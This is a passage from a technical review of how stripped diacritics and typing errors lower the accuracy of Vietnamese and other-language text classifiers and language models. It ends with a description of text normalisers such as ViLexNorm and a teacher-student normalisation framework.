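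With all diacritics removed, PhoBERT lost 18.60 points on emotion recognition, 13.86 on sentiment, 9.71 on hate speech and 4.99 on spam reviews. ViSoBERT lost 7.40, 4.84, 3.90 and 2.94 points on the same tasks. Its lead over PhoBERT on emotion recognition therefore grew from 3.3 points to 14.5. Deleting every emoji from the emotion dataset lowered ViSoBERT's score by only 1.33 points.

Accuracy does not show all of the damage. PhoBERT's accuracy on hate speech fell from 87.32% to 81.25%, which is lower than the 83.1% a program would score by labelling every comment "clean". PhoBERT was still much more useful than that program, with a macro-F1 of 55.43 against 30.2.

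Removing diacritics from a quarter of the words that had them lowered all three encoders' emotion scores by 3.7 to 4.7 points. PhoBERT's loss then grew roughly in proportion to the share of words stripped. More than half of ViSoBERT's total loss had already occurred at 25%, and it scored slightly higher at 100% than at 75%. That 0.35-point difference is about the effect of classifying one Surprise comment differently, so it is probably noise.

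### Why the losses differ between encoders and tasks

Nguyen and colleagues attribute ViSoBERT's smaller losses to its pre-training on Vietnamese social media, where many people omit diacritics. Neither model size nor the amount of pre-training text explains the difference. ViSoBERT has 97 million parameters, compared with 370 million for PhoBERT-large and 550 million for TwHIN-BERT-large, and it was pre-trained on 1 GB of text, compared with 20 GB for PhoBERT.

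TwHIN-BERT, whose pre-training text was also informal, lost nearly as much as PhoBERT on emotion and more on hate speech. Nguyen and colleagues point out that few people in Vietnam use Twitter, so informal text probably helps only if enough of it is Vietnamese. The three encoders differ in both pre-training text and tokeniser, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

The differences between tasks are harder to explain. The number of training examples may be one factor. PhoBERT and ViSoBERT had their largest losses on the emotion and sentiment datasets, which have 5,548 and 5,100 examples, while the spam and hate speech datasets have 14,306 and 24,048. If Nguyen and colleagues also removed diacritics from the training text, a classifier with more examples had a better chance of learning what the unmarked spellings mean. The type of clue may also matter. A classifier can often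 tell from a text's general subject that it does not review the product, but the emotion in a short comment may depend on one or two words.

Some comments also contain no diacritics. When Ha and colleagues removed the diacritics from the same test sets in 2026, in a study described below, 8.5% of the hate speech comments did not change, compared with 0.1% of the emotion comments.

Hateful span detection does not fit this account. It has only 8,844 training comments and its spans are often a single syllable, so there is little redundancy to make up for missing diacritics. Yet removing all diacritics lowered the three encoders' scores by only 0.11 to 0.32 points. Nguyen and colleagues do not explain this. Perhaps the spans contain a fairly small set of recurring insults, and a model can learn their forms without diacritics during fine-tuning.

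### What the Vietnamese experiment leaves out

The paper's wording suggests that Nguyen and colleagues stripped the training text as well as the test text, and the span scores support this. For all three encoders, removing 25% of the diacritics did more harm than removing all of them. PhoBERT, for example, lost 0.80 points at 25%, 1.14 at 75% and 0.13 at 100%. If the model had learned only from text with diacritics, removing them all should have done the most harm, because it would create the greatest mismatch between training and test text. Stripping the training text at the same rate would explain the pattern. At 100% each insult has one spelling in both sets, while at 50% it has two, so the model has fewer examples of each.

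A classifier trained only on correctly marked comments could therefore lose more than the table shows.

Nguyen and colleagues also did not test restored text, in which a program puts the diacritics back before classification, so it is unknown how much of the loss this would recover on any of the five tasks. Such a test was feasible, since Le-Hong (2021) had already combined the two steps in *Diacritics generation and application in hate speech detection on Vietnamese social networks*. Finally, Nguyen and colleagues report a single score for each stripped condition, without the spread over repeated training runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

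### Vietnamese classifiers without fine-tuning

*How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?* (Ha, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) tested four "decision models", which receive a text and a list of labels with written descriptions, and select a label without generating any other text. The models received no labelled examples or fine-tuning. Ha and colleagues removed all diacritics from the test inputs of 13 classification settings, including UIT-VSMEC and ViHSD. They work at the same university as the ViSoBERT team and apply a new method to partly the same data, so their study is not an independent replication.

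The table shows macro-F1 before and after stripping diacritics. UIT-VSFC is a collection of student feedback. The last column gives the average change over the 12 settings that all four models could handle.

| Model | Emotion (UIT-VSMEC) | Hate speech (ViHSD) | Sentiment (UIT-VSFC) | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 51.54 → 32.90 | 59.68 → 43.61 | 73.22 → 60.83 | −9.51 |
| LAYA | 29.53 → 13.68 | 39.03 → 30.53 | 53.67 → 40.31 | −13.77 |
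| GLiNER | 5.10 → 4.48 | 6.25 → 6.23 | 39.49 → 5.37 | −14.75 |
| Quyet | 55.14 → 28.76 | 16.36 → 10.43 | 57.80 → 43.19 | −15.47 |

Scores fell in 47 of the 48 combinations of model and setting. GLiNER's scores on emotion and hate speech fell only slightly, but this doesn't show robustness, because they were already too low to fall much. It labelled 6,678 of the 6,680 unaltered ViHSD comments "hate". On student feedback, where it had been somewhat useful before the diacritics were removed, it then labelled 3,112 of 3,166 comments "neutral".

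JEV, a commercial model and the strongest of the four, lost 18.64 points on emotion, almost exactly as much as the fine-tuned PhoBERT. On hate speech it lost 16.07 points, far more than PhoBERT's 9.71. Fine-tuning on stripped comments, which JEV did not receive, may have helped PhoBERT, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Removing diacritics changed an average of 19.6% of JEV's answers across the 12 settings. It turned 11.7% of all answers from right to wrong and 4.2% from wrong to right, and the other changes were from one wrong label to another. It changed more than half of LAYA's answers.

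Ha and colleagues also tested artificial teencode and typos, which cost the models an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points and 2.9 to 4.5 points respectively. They conclude that missing diacritics do considerably more damage. However, stripping also altered much more of the text: 18.3% of characters, compared with 4.9% for typos and 2.1% for teencode. Dividing each average loss by the percentage of characters altered gives a rough comparison:

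| Model | Points lost per 1% altered: diacritics | Typos | Teencode |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LAYA | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| GLiNER | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Quyet | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

By this measure, a missing diacritic is about as harmful as a typo, but a Vietnamese message written without diacritics is missing so many that the total harm is larger. The comparison is crude, partly because the typo generator sometimes removed diacritics too. Still, the density of diacritics is probably a large part of why removing them does more harm in Vietnamese than in most languages.

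### Large language models and French accents

Ha and colleagues compared their models with general-purpose large language models such as GPT-4.1 only on unaltered Vietnamese. In October 2026, Yu, Xie and colleagues tested large language models on altered French text (*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, 2026). They used three Qwen3 and three Gemma-3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions in seven tasks, including rating product reviews, reading comprehension and mathematics. Yu and colleagues removed the diacritics from about 5% of the words in each question, and then from about 10%.

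At 10%, average accuracy over the seven tasks fell by between 0.1 and 0.9 points. Gemma-3-27B gave one fewer correct answer out of 1,120, and the worst-affected model, Gemma-3-12B, gave ten fewer. On review rating, the task most like those in the Vietnamese studies, four models got between one and four more reviews wrong out of 160, and the other two got two more right. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

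Individual answers did change, sometimes for no obvious reason. One question asked for 30,000 divided by 10 and then by 10 again. Qwen3-14B correctly chose 300 when two words had lost their accents, but chose a different number when a third word lost its accent too.

These effects are much smaller than the Vietnamese ones, but the test was also milder. In the Vietnamese comment about the toy, 12 of the 14 syllables have marks, so stripping a quarter of the marked words would alter about a fifth of the text, twice as much as the heavier French condition. To keep the correct answers valid, Yu and colleagues also left unchanged several short words that become different words without their accents, such as "où" (where), which becomes "ou" (or), and "sûr" (sure), which becomes "sur" (on). This excluded some of the changes most likely to mislead a model. Their experiment shows that these models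 tolerate a few missing accents when the words remain recognisable, but a French message typed with no accents at all could be harder for them.

### Other languages and other tasks

For several other languages, the available measurements come from tasks other than classification. They test the same mechanisms but do not show how many labels a classifier would get wrong.

In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) tested UDPipe on Czech text without diacritics. UDPipe analyses grammar and finds the dictionary form of each word. One of its components is a BERT model that ignores diacritics, so they expected the program to cope with unmarked text. It did better than a version without BERT, but its performance was still "severely reduced", especially at finding dictionary forms. They attribute this to UDPipe's other word and character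 vectors, which do not ignore diacritics.

Removing diacritics from Yoruba, a tonal language of Nigeria and Benin, creates ambiguity as severe as in Vietnamese. *The Effect of Domain and Diacritics in Yorùbá-English Neural Machine Translation* (2021) lists five words that all become "ede" without their marks: "language", "crayfish", "trap", "balcony" and the name of a town. Online articles, including the BBC's, often omit the marks.

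*Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) describes translation programs trained on Yoruba text with and without diacritics. The diacritics helped when the training text was very different from the test text, but the programs no longer needed them after fine-tuning on text from the same domain as the test. With enough relevant examples, the programs could apparently learn to work out the intended word from context. This fits the idea that a classifier fine-tuned on many unmarked comments loses less accuracy than one fine-tuned on few.

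*The Challenge of Diacritics in Yorùbá Embeddings* (2020), however, found that Yoruba word vectors scored better on tests of word similarity and analogy when they were learned from text without diacritics. Both the marked and unmarked versions used the same Wikipedia articles. The improvement may be because merging several spellings gives the model more examples of the merged form, which could outweigh the lost distinctions when there is little training text. But similarity tests present words in isolation, so they do not show whether a classifier could still tell the Yoruba words for "crayfish" and "language" apart in a sentence without their marks.

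Missing diacritics in training data can also affect a model. *Neurograf v1* (October 2026), a paper on a family of Romanian language models, describes missing diacritics as one of the largest obvious, avoidable defects in Romanian web text. The developers could not separate the effect on their models from the effects of other factors, so the size of the harm remains unknown.

### Stripping diacritics on purpose

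In an April 2025 opinion piece, Gorman and Pinter argue that developers should not strip diacritics in most cases. They recommend Unicode normalisation instead. Their Hindi parsing experiment supports normalisation but did not test stripping.

Gorman and Pinter's evidence against stripping diacritics consists mainly of individual cases. GreekBERT performs poorly at analysing the forms of Greek words, "perhaps as a result" of its unaccented pre-training text. In a Spanish sentence with a feminine subject, removing the accent from "burlándose" (mocking) made a translation program use a masculine form in Hebrew. Gorman and Pinter suggest that the unfamiliar spelling prevented the program from connecting the word to its subject. They also point out that anyone who uses a pre-trained model inherits its developers' decision about diacritics. Documentation often omits how the developers prepared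 the text, and it is not obvious how to add words with diacritics to the vocabulary of a finished model.

The case for stripping is stronger in languages that people normally write without marks. Gorman and Pinter's own token counts, for one passage in each language, show the difference:

| Passage | LLaMA | Multilingual BERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, marked → stripped | 63 → 62 | 61 → 60 | 57 → 56 |
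| Arabic, marked → stripped | 62 → 28 | 47 → 12 | 77 → 26 |
| Hebrew, marked → stripped | 98 → 42 | 58 → 20 | 42 → 17 |

Removing diacritics saves only one token in Spanish, a small gain for the information lost. In Arabic, the drop from 47 tokens to 12 makes the benefit look larger than it is, because multilingual BERT replaced three of the stripped words with its "unknown" marker. Fewer tokens do not guarantee more accurate labels, but a model trained mostly on Arabic without diacritics is likely to handle such text best.

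BioMistral defined Romanian medical terms better when they were written without diacritics, according to a 2025 result that Gorman and Pinter cite. This extends the argument to a language whose standard spelling requires diacritics. But the test used only 100 pairs of terms and definitions in French and Romanian, and English made up 98.75% of the model's pre-training text. The test also measured the quality of definitions, not classification.

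Unmarked text can cause problems even where it is standard. Gorman and Pinter report that social scientists who ran unmarked Hebrew speech recognition output through grammatical analysis programs often got errors, because many unmarked Hebrew words are ambiguous. However, adding diacritics does not reliably help large language models. *When Similar Means Different* (June 2026) tested such models on identifying related words in Arabic and Hebrew, and found that adding diacritics produced small gains for some models and modest losses for others.

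## Experiments that add misspellings

The harm from accidental misspellings depends on the classifier and the task. In a 2007 study, topic classifiers lost little accuracy with up to 40% of words misspelled. In 2020, replacing 5% of the characters in film reviews lowered the F1 of BERT, a fine-tuned encoder, by 9 to 14 points. In 2021, a related encoder, RoBERTa, lost 12 to 19 points on sentiment and question classification with a single wrong letter per text. Large language models tested in 2025 and 2026 usually lost only a few points on classification when about one word in ten contained a typo, though the losses varied between languages.

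### Topic classifiers

Sperduti and Moreo describe a 2007 study, *How Much Noise Is Too Much*, in which Agarwal, Godbole and colleagues added misspellings with a program called SpellMess. The program inserts, deletes and replaces letters and imitates slips onto neighbouring keys. The team ran it on two standard collections, Reuters-21578 (news stories) and 20 Newsgroups (messages from online discussion groups), and tested two older types of classifier, naive Bayes and the support vector machine. Corrupting up to 40% of the words reduced accuracy less than the team had expected.

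Agarwal and colleagues suggested that many of the corrupted words revealed little about the topic, and that enough useful ones remained. It probably also helped that both classifiers used a "bag of words", a count of how often each word occurs, regardless of order. Such a classifier ignores a misspelled word that never occurs in the training text. A subword tokeniser instead splits the word into fragments, which can be misleading. For example, BERT's tokeniser splits "rathee", a typo for "rather", into "rat" and "hee".

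### Fine-tuned encoders

In *Noisy Text Data*, Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020) tested how well BERT labels film reviews as positive or negative when they contain typing errors. They replaced a fixed percentage of the characters in each review with characters from neighbouring keys, so that "d" might become "s" or "f". They did this to the whole dataset before splitting it, so the fine-tuning text was as noisy as the test text.

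Changing a small percentage of characters misspells a much larger percentage of words. If each letter has a 5% chance of being wrong, a five-letter word has a 77% chance (0.95^5) of containing no errors, so 23% of such words contain at least one. The second column of the table applies this calculation to the other rates. In one 12-word example from the paper, a 5% rate misspelled four words. IMDB consists of full reviews, and SST-2 consists of single sentences or phrases from reviews.

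| Characters replaced | Five-letter words altered | F1 on IMDB | F1 on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 2.5% | 12% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 23% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 41% | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 15% | 56% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 67% | 0.44 | 0.54 |

Replacing 10% of characters therefore alters about as many words as Agarwal and colleagues did at their highest rate, but it lowered BERT's F1 by 0.31 on IMDB and 0.19 on SST-2. The studies used different tasks and models, so comparing them does not show which of these caused the difference in results.

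The IMDB scores at high error rates are suspicious. IMDB's F1 fell further than the scores on single sentences, although redundancy should protect long reviews better. At a 20% error rate it was below the roughly 0.5 expected from random guessing, even though BERT had been fine-tuned on 25,000 equally noisy reviews. Fine-tuning may have failed at these rates. BERT's limit of 512 pieces per text may also have contributed, because misspelled words split into more pieces, so less of a long review fits. The scores at 2.5% and 5% are more informative, and those rates are closer to ordinary typing.

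In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) fine-tuned four models on clean text and corrupted only the test texts, making at most one change to each. One task, TREC, was to assign questions to 50 types, such as "distance" for a question about the length of a coastline. Another was to judge the sentiment of film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The table shows scores for RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and ELMo, an older model that builds word vectors from characters instead of subword pieces.

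| Change to the test text | Questions: RoBERTa | Questions: ELMo | Sentiment: RoBERTa | Sentiment: ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 87.6 |
| Letter inserted | 79.2 | 80.4 | 79.3 | 79.7 |
| Letter deleted | 78.9 | 78.5 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| Neighbouring key | 76.3 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 76.2 |
| Letters swapped | 76.7 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 78.1 |
| Letter repeated | 80.8 | 79.6 | 79.3 | 78.4 |
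| Common misspelling | 60.5 | 61.9 | 64.0 | 64.1 |

Sperduti and Moreo report that RoBERTa lost 33% accuracy in text classification and 30% in sentiment analysis in this study. These figures are percentage points, and they apply only to the last row, where the program replaced words with misspellings from a Wikipedia list. With random one-letter errors, RoBERTa lost 12 to 19 points and ELMo lost 4 to 11. ELMo may have lost less because it does not depend on subword pieces, but it also started with lower scores.

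Human readers had much less trouble. Twenty participants judged 94% of a sample of altered texts to be understandable and unchanged in meaning. The sample included texts with a repeated word or a wrong verb form.

With one character-level change per text, RoBERTa lost an average of 17.1 points on questions and 18.4 on sentiment. Allowing up to four changes raised those losses only to 18.9 and 21.9, and it is unclear why the first error should do so much more harm than the next three. Moradi and Samwald also describe the sentiment task as having five classes, yet their BERT scored 92.2% on it, while Kumar and colleagues' smaller BERT reached an F1 of only 0.89 on the easier two-class version. The description or the scores may be wrong.

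By comparison, Kumar and colleagues' lowest error rate, two or three wrong letters in a 100-character review, lowered BERT's F1 on SST-2 by only 0.03. Train-test mismatch may explain part of the difference, since Moradi and Samwald's models were trained only on clean text.

### How many errors people make

Which of these experiments are realistic depends on how often people misspell words. Náplava and colleagues estimated error rates from collections of texts in which annotators had corrected every mistake. Essays by native-speaking students had errors in 4.7% of tokens (words and punctuation marks) in English and 5.8% in Czech. The rate was 15.6% in Czech web discussions and 22.1% in essays by people learning Czech. These figures include mistakes in grammar, punctuation and word order, so the share of misspelled words is lower.

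*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), a paper on language models that grade text, cites a 2014 study by Lyddy and colleagues in which roughly a quarter of the words in text messages deviated from standard spelling. But many such deviations are probably deliberate abbreviations.

By these measures, Kumar and colleagues' error rates of 2.5% and 5% of characters are plausible for informal writing, but Agarwal and colleagues' rate of 40% of words is extreme.

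Náplava and colleagues used their estimates to build KaziText, a program that inserts errors in the proportions found in a given group of writers. They varied the error rate up to 30% of tokens. Performance in grammatical analysis, finding names and translation fell roughly linearly as errors increased. Learners and native speakers of Czech make different mixtures of mistakes, but at the same overall rate, their errors harmed translation about equally. Náplava and colleagues conclude that the number of errors matters far more than their type.

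Converting text to lower case affects some tasks much more than others. It lowered the F1 score of a program that finds names, which relies on capital letters, by more than 30 points in both English and Czech. It made no measurable difference to models that identify what a user wants from a voice assistant, according to *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026).

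Finding a word's dictionary form was the grammatical task most sensitive to errors. The program made 20 times as many mistakes on text with Czech learners' errors as on clean text. It had to produce every letter of the correct form from a misspelled word, whereas a classifier only has to choose the right label.

### Synthetic and natural errors

Experiments that add random misspellings can overstate how much accuracy is lost on real text, because they produce many different misspellings of each word, while real writers tend to repeat a few. Replacing one letter of "nature" with a neighbouring key gives up to about 36 different forms. If a training set contained 1,000 such errors spread evenly over those forms, a classifier would have only about 28 examples of each. If writers instead made the same mistake in 900 of the 1,000 cases, the classifier could learn that form almost like an ordinary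 word.

Agarwal and colleagues tested classifiers on call-centre logs, emails and text messages, as well as on artificially corrupted collections. Sperduti and Moreo report that the same types of classifier did better on the naturally noisy text. Agarwal and colleagues attributed this to people using the same abbreviations consistently and repeating their own errors. However, the natural and artificial texts came from different collections, so the type of error was not the only difference.

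In a 2021 experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, also described by Sperduti and Moreo, people retyped questions without correcting their mistakes, which kept the content the same. On average, errors inserted by a program were slightly more harmful to question-answering systems than the typists' own errors.

KaziText reproduces how often each group makes each type of mistake, but not the particular misspellings that people favour, because it creates most spelling errors by changing random letters or substituting another real word, such as "brake" for "break".

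In Moradi and Samwald's results, by contrast, the common misspellings did the most harm. A repeated misspelling is easier for a model only if the model has learned it, and their fine-tuning text was clean. The test may also have altered more than one word per text, since two of their printed examples contain two misspellings each.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three sources of typos: random letter changes, real edits from Wikipedia's revision history, and its own program, MulTypo. MulTypo follows the keyboard layout of each language and puts more errors in long words and towards the ends of words. The table shows the accuracy of one model, Gemma-3-4B, on two tasks in English, German, French and Hindi. One of them, inference, is a classification task in which the model decides whether one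 sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would score 33% on average.

| Typos per 100 words | Inference: random | Inference: Wikipedia | Inference: MulTypo | Maths: random | Maths: Wikipedia | Maths: MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56.25 | 57.65 | 55.83 | 46.90 | 53.30 | 53.80 |
| 40 | 48.83 | 50.20 | 49.30 | 26.00 | 36.20 | 42.70 |
| 70 | 40.67 | 38.80 | 43.20 | 12.00 | 16.40 | 38.80 |

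On inference, the source of the typos made little difference at 10 and 40 typos per 100 words, with real edits 1.4 points less harmful than random changes at both rates. At 70, real edits were 1.9 points more harmful. The source made a much larger difference to the maths scores. One likely reason is that MulTypo never alters numbers, including those written as words. The Wikipedia edits also include some that change a word to one with a different meaning, which no reader could treat as a typo.

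For classification, then, random corruption probably exaggerates the harm somewhat, but the comparisons do not support a large or consistent correction.

### Large language models

Early tests of large language models mostly used errors chosen to make the models give wrong answers. In their 2025 survey, Sperduti and Moreo report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost performance on AdvGLUE++, a set of standard tasks that researchers altered with attack programs. On its predecessor, AdvGLUE, both were more robust than smaller models such as DeBERTa-large. The number and type of misspellings in these benchmarks are not specified, so the results are of little use for judging the effect of accidental typos.

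Later tests with accidental errors suggest that the loss in classification has shrunk. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. At 10 typos per 100 words, the Qwen models' average score on inference was almost unchanged. Even at 70 typos per 100 words, the OLMo models, trained mainly on English, lost less than 10 points. Scores on other tasks fell more. At 10 typos per 100 words, Qwen's reading comprehension score fell from over 50% to about 45%.

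Yu and colleagues, whose French test of missing accents appears above, also tested keyboard typos in 10% of words and missing apostrophes in 5%. Averaged over all three alterations and seven tasks, the heavier versions cost each model between 0.6 and 1.8 points:

| Model | Original accuracy | Altered accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.96 | 72.17 | −1.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.39 | 77.08 | −1.31 |
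| Qwen3-32B | 80.65 | 79.97 | −0.68 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.41 | 61.07 | −1.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.86 | 74.70 | −1.16 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.66 | 78.04 | −0.62 |

Typos were the most harmful of the three alterations, so their effect alone was larger than these averages. Within each family, larger models lost less. Zhao and colleagues found the same for Gemma, whose relative loss at 10 typos per 100 words fell from 9.9% for the smallest model to 3.7% for the largest. They did not find it for Qwen, whose smallest and largest models both lost 5.7%.

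None of these experiments reran the 2020 and 2021 tests, so the improvement was not measured like for like. The closest to a direct comparison is *Mind the Gap* (2026), which tests a large language model against two older tools at finding personal data such as names. On misspelled text, the language model's F1 was 0.869, compared with 0.659 for Presidio, which relies on fixed patterns, and 0.522 for spaCy, which uses a smaller neural network. On informal text the gap was much narrower, at 0.833 against about 0.77 for both tools, so the language model's advantage on misspelled text is probably not just due to being better at the task in general. *Mind the Gap* suggests that the model does better because its pre-training text included misspellings from the internet.

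Some large language models still handle typos badly. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* covers 41 models that identified users' requests without task-specific training. Random letter errors lowered accuracy more than removing punctuation, changing to lower case or swapping neighbouring words, and their effect varied most between models. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean text, 71.8%, but letter errors lowered its score by nearly nine times as many points as that of its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The test used only 500 requests and one random set of typos, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, accuracy on clean text is a poor guide to accuracy on misspelled text.

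Worked examples in the prompt do not solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues gave the models up to five examples. Gemma's and Qwen's scores rose with up to three, but the gap between their scores on clean and misspelled text stayed about the same.

Typos can also make a model's confidence scores less reliable. Developers often let software act on a classifier's answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, and send the rest to a person. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested this with JEV and LAYA, two of the decision models that Ha and colleagues used for Vietnamese. A threshold that guaranteed a certain accuracy on clean text no longer did so on text with ordinary typing errors. Even a probability of 0.9999 did not ensure that an answer would stay the same after a single typo. Yu and colleagues also found that the probabilities from all six of their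 models became less accurate as the French text became noisier.

### Differences between languages

Zhao and colleagues also compared languages. The table shows the relative change in each language's average score, across all tasks available in that language, at 10 typos per 100 words.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +2.0% | −5.6% | −3.0% |
| German | −1.5% | −4.0% | −6.4% |
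| French | −2.8% | −3.3% | −6.3% |
| Greek | +0.2% | −6.5% | −5.1% |
| Arabic | −9.7% | −5.5% | −6.9% |
| Russian | −11.9% | −4.7% | −15.8% |
| Hindi | −9.4% | −10.0% | −8.6% |
| Bengali | −10.6% | −17.5% | −5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in English and other languages that use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of training text. Gemma's results fit this fairly well, apart from Greek, but Qwen lost more in English than in French, German, Russian or Arabic. Hindi is the only language in which all three families lost more than 8%. These averages include maths and translation, which are more sensitive to typos than inference, so the losses in classification alone are probably smaller.

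Vietnamese was not among these languages, but in the tests by Ha and colleagues typos did much less harm than removing all diacritics.

In Japanese, a typing slip can change more than one letter because people usually type the sound of a word in Roman letters, which software converts into Japanese characters. Typing "sanak" instead of "sanka" (participation), for example, produces two unrelated characters followed by a stray "k". Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, tested eleven models with up to 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions, altering about 10% of the eligible characters or words. Swapped and replaced letters consistently lowered accuracy. Replacing a word with another that sounds the same had little effect, although their program made this change only for a short list of words. The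 questions tested knowledge and common sense, so the effect on Japanese emotion or hate speech classifiers could differ.

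## How normalisers work and how accurate they are

The best normalisers of Vietnamese social media text correct about five in six non-standard words and wrongly change about one correct word in a hundred. A simple lookup table comes close to them in Vietnamese but does far worse in Turkish. Programs that only restore diacritics get more than 98% of words right in 12 languages, including Vietnamese, but only about 85% in Yoruba. Large language models have not consistently beaten small specialised models at either task, although the published tests used models that are now well behind the best.

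### Measuring a normaliser

A normaliser can fail by leaving a non-standard word uncorrected or by changing a word that was already right. Nguyen and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on the Vietnamese normalisation framework, use three measures to separate these failures:

recall = non-standard words corrected / all non-standard words

precision = non-standard words corrected / all words the normaliser changed

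integrity score = correct words left unchanged / all correct words

F1 combines precision and recall as it does for classifiers. A program that changes nothing has a perfect integrity score and a recall of zero, so neither figure means much alone. Precision falls when the normaliser changes a correct word or replaces a non-standard word with the wrong standard one.

Plain accuracy, the share of all words that end up right, makes normalisers look better than they are. If 17% of the words in a collection need changing, a program that does nothing is 83% accurate. Rob van der Goot's *error reduction rate* (ERR) corrects for this:

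ERR = (accuracy after normalisation − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

A program that changes nothing has an ERR of 0%, and a perfect normaliser has an ERR of 100%. A negative ERR means that the program damaged more words than it corrected. The formula has the same form as the share of loss recovered, but it counts words instead of a classifier's labels, so a high ERR does not guarantee better classification. ERR also does not show how many correct words a normaliser damages. Given 100 non-standard words, a program that corrects 60 and damages nothing scores 60%, and so does one that corrects 80 but damages 20 words that were already correct.

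### ViLexNorm

Most Vietnamese normalisers learn from *ViLexNorm* (Nguyen, Le and Nguyen, 2024), which pairs 10,467 Facebook and TikTok comments with versions in standard spelling. Six native speakers aged 20 to 22 wrote the standard versions, at about ten seconds and two US cents per comment. Two of the six also co-wrote the paper, and they checked samples of the others' work. They agreed that 88.46% of the sampled sentences were completely normalised, so even people disagree about roughly one sentence in nine.

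The comments contain 20,061 non-standard words but only 3,489 distinct pairs of a non-standard and a standard form. The same respellings therefore recur often, which helps any program that can memorise them. But some words have many variants. The annotators found 53 non-standard spellings of "không" (no) and 50 of "rồi" (already).

About 17% of the words in ViLexNorm need changing. This overstates the rate in ordinary comments, because the team discarded every sentence already in standard spelling. They also removed all emoji.

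### Dictionaries and regular expressions

The simplest normaliser is a dictionary that lists non-standard words with their replacements, so that "cty", for example, is replaced with "công ty" (company). It is fast and easy to inspect, but it misses any spelling it doesn't list. It also ignores context. The Vietnamese "ca" may be an abbreviation of "công an" (police) or an ordinary word for a cup, and a dictionary with one entry for "ca" will get one of these uses wrong.

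A regular expression describes a pattern of letters instead of a single spelling. For example, one pattern can match "vui" (happy) with any number of extra i's at the end, while a dictionary would need a separate entry for each spelling. But someone has to write each pattern by hand.

Each method corrects some words that the other misses. In examples from the framework paper, only the regular expressions turned "hkk" into "không", and only the dictionary turned "thoai" into "thôi" (an informal particle).

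### Ranking candidates

A program can also propose several replacements for each word and pick the best. MoNoise, which van der Goot released in 2019, works this way. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it collects candidates from a spelling corrector and from word embeddings, which are vectors learned from the contexts in which words occur. The spelling corrector finds words with similar letters, while the embeddings can also suggest words that are spelled quite differently but occur in similar sentences. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, then ranks the candidates using features of each.

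MoNoise began with English and later covered Dutch, Spanish, Turkish, Slovenian, Croatian and Serbian. It can only choose from the candidates it has collected, so better ranking will not help if the right word is not among them.

### Rewriting whole sentences

A sequence-to-sequence model treats normalisation as translation from non-standard to standard spelling. An encoder processes the whole comment, and a decoder generates a new version one piece at a time. The model can use context to determine what "ca" means and can expand one word into several. But because it rewrites the whole comment, it may drop, repeat or alter words that were already right.

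In the ViLexNorm paper, Nguyen and colleagues trained four kinds of sequence model on their collection. The two older types of neural network, an LSTM and a BiGRU, had ERRs of −438% and −25%. The LSTM's output contained more than five times as many wrong words as the original comments. A transformer trained from scratch reached 34%, and BARTpho reached 58%.

BARTpho had a large advantage because its developers had pre-trained it to reconstruct corrupted Vietnamese sentences, which is close to what a normaliser has to do. The form of the input also mattered, as a version that received text with the syllables of each word joined together scored only 23%. The program that joins the syllables may make mistakes on non-standard text.

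### The Vietnamese framework

ViLexNorm has few comments by the standards of machine learning, and correcting more by hand is slow. Nguyen and colleagues therefore built a framework that trains a normaliser on both the hand-corrected comments and a larger set of uncorrected ones. They tried it with BARTpho, PhoBERT and ViSoBERT.

**Aligned tokens.** The framework keeps the original comment and its standard version in step, piece by piece, so that the model learns which piece replaces which. This is difficult because the two versions often differ in length. When the standard version has more pieces, the program inserts blanks into the original. When it has fewer, the program adds deletion markers to the standard version. With ViSoBERT's tokeniser, "ca màk hay z qá" (the police are always like that) lines up as follows:

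| Original | ca | (blank) | mà | k | hay | z | qá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | công | an | mà | (delete) | hay | vậy | quá |

During training, the program gets the positions of the blanks from the standard version, which isn't available for a new comment. A small additional classifier therefore uses the vector for each piece to predict how many blanks for extra words should follow it. In this example, it should predict one after "ca" and none elsewhere. The model then fills every position with a standard piece or a deletion marker.

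The student is the normaliser, which is first trained on the ViLexNorm comments. It then predicts corrections for uncorrected comments from five classification datasets, including UIT-VSMEC, ViHSD, ViHOS and ViSpamReviews. Splitting these uncorrected comments into sentences gives 121,087 entries.

**The teacher.** Some of the student's proposals are wrong, so a second network, the teacher, weighs them against a dictionary and a set of regular expressions. It gives each source a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the context. For a given word, the teacher's verdict q is a weighted average:

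q = (Σ aⱼqⱼ + aₛp + aᵤu) / Z

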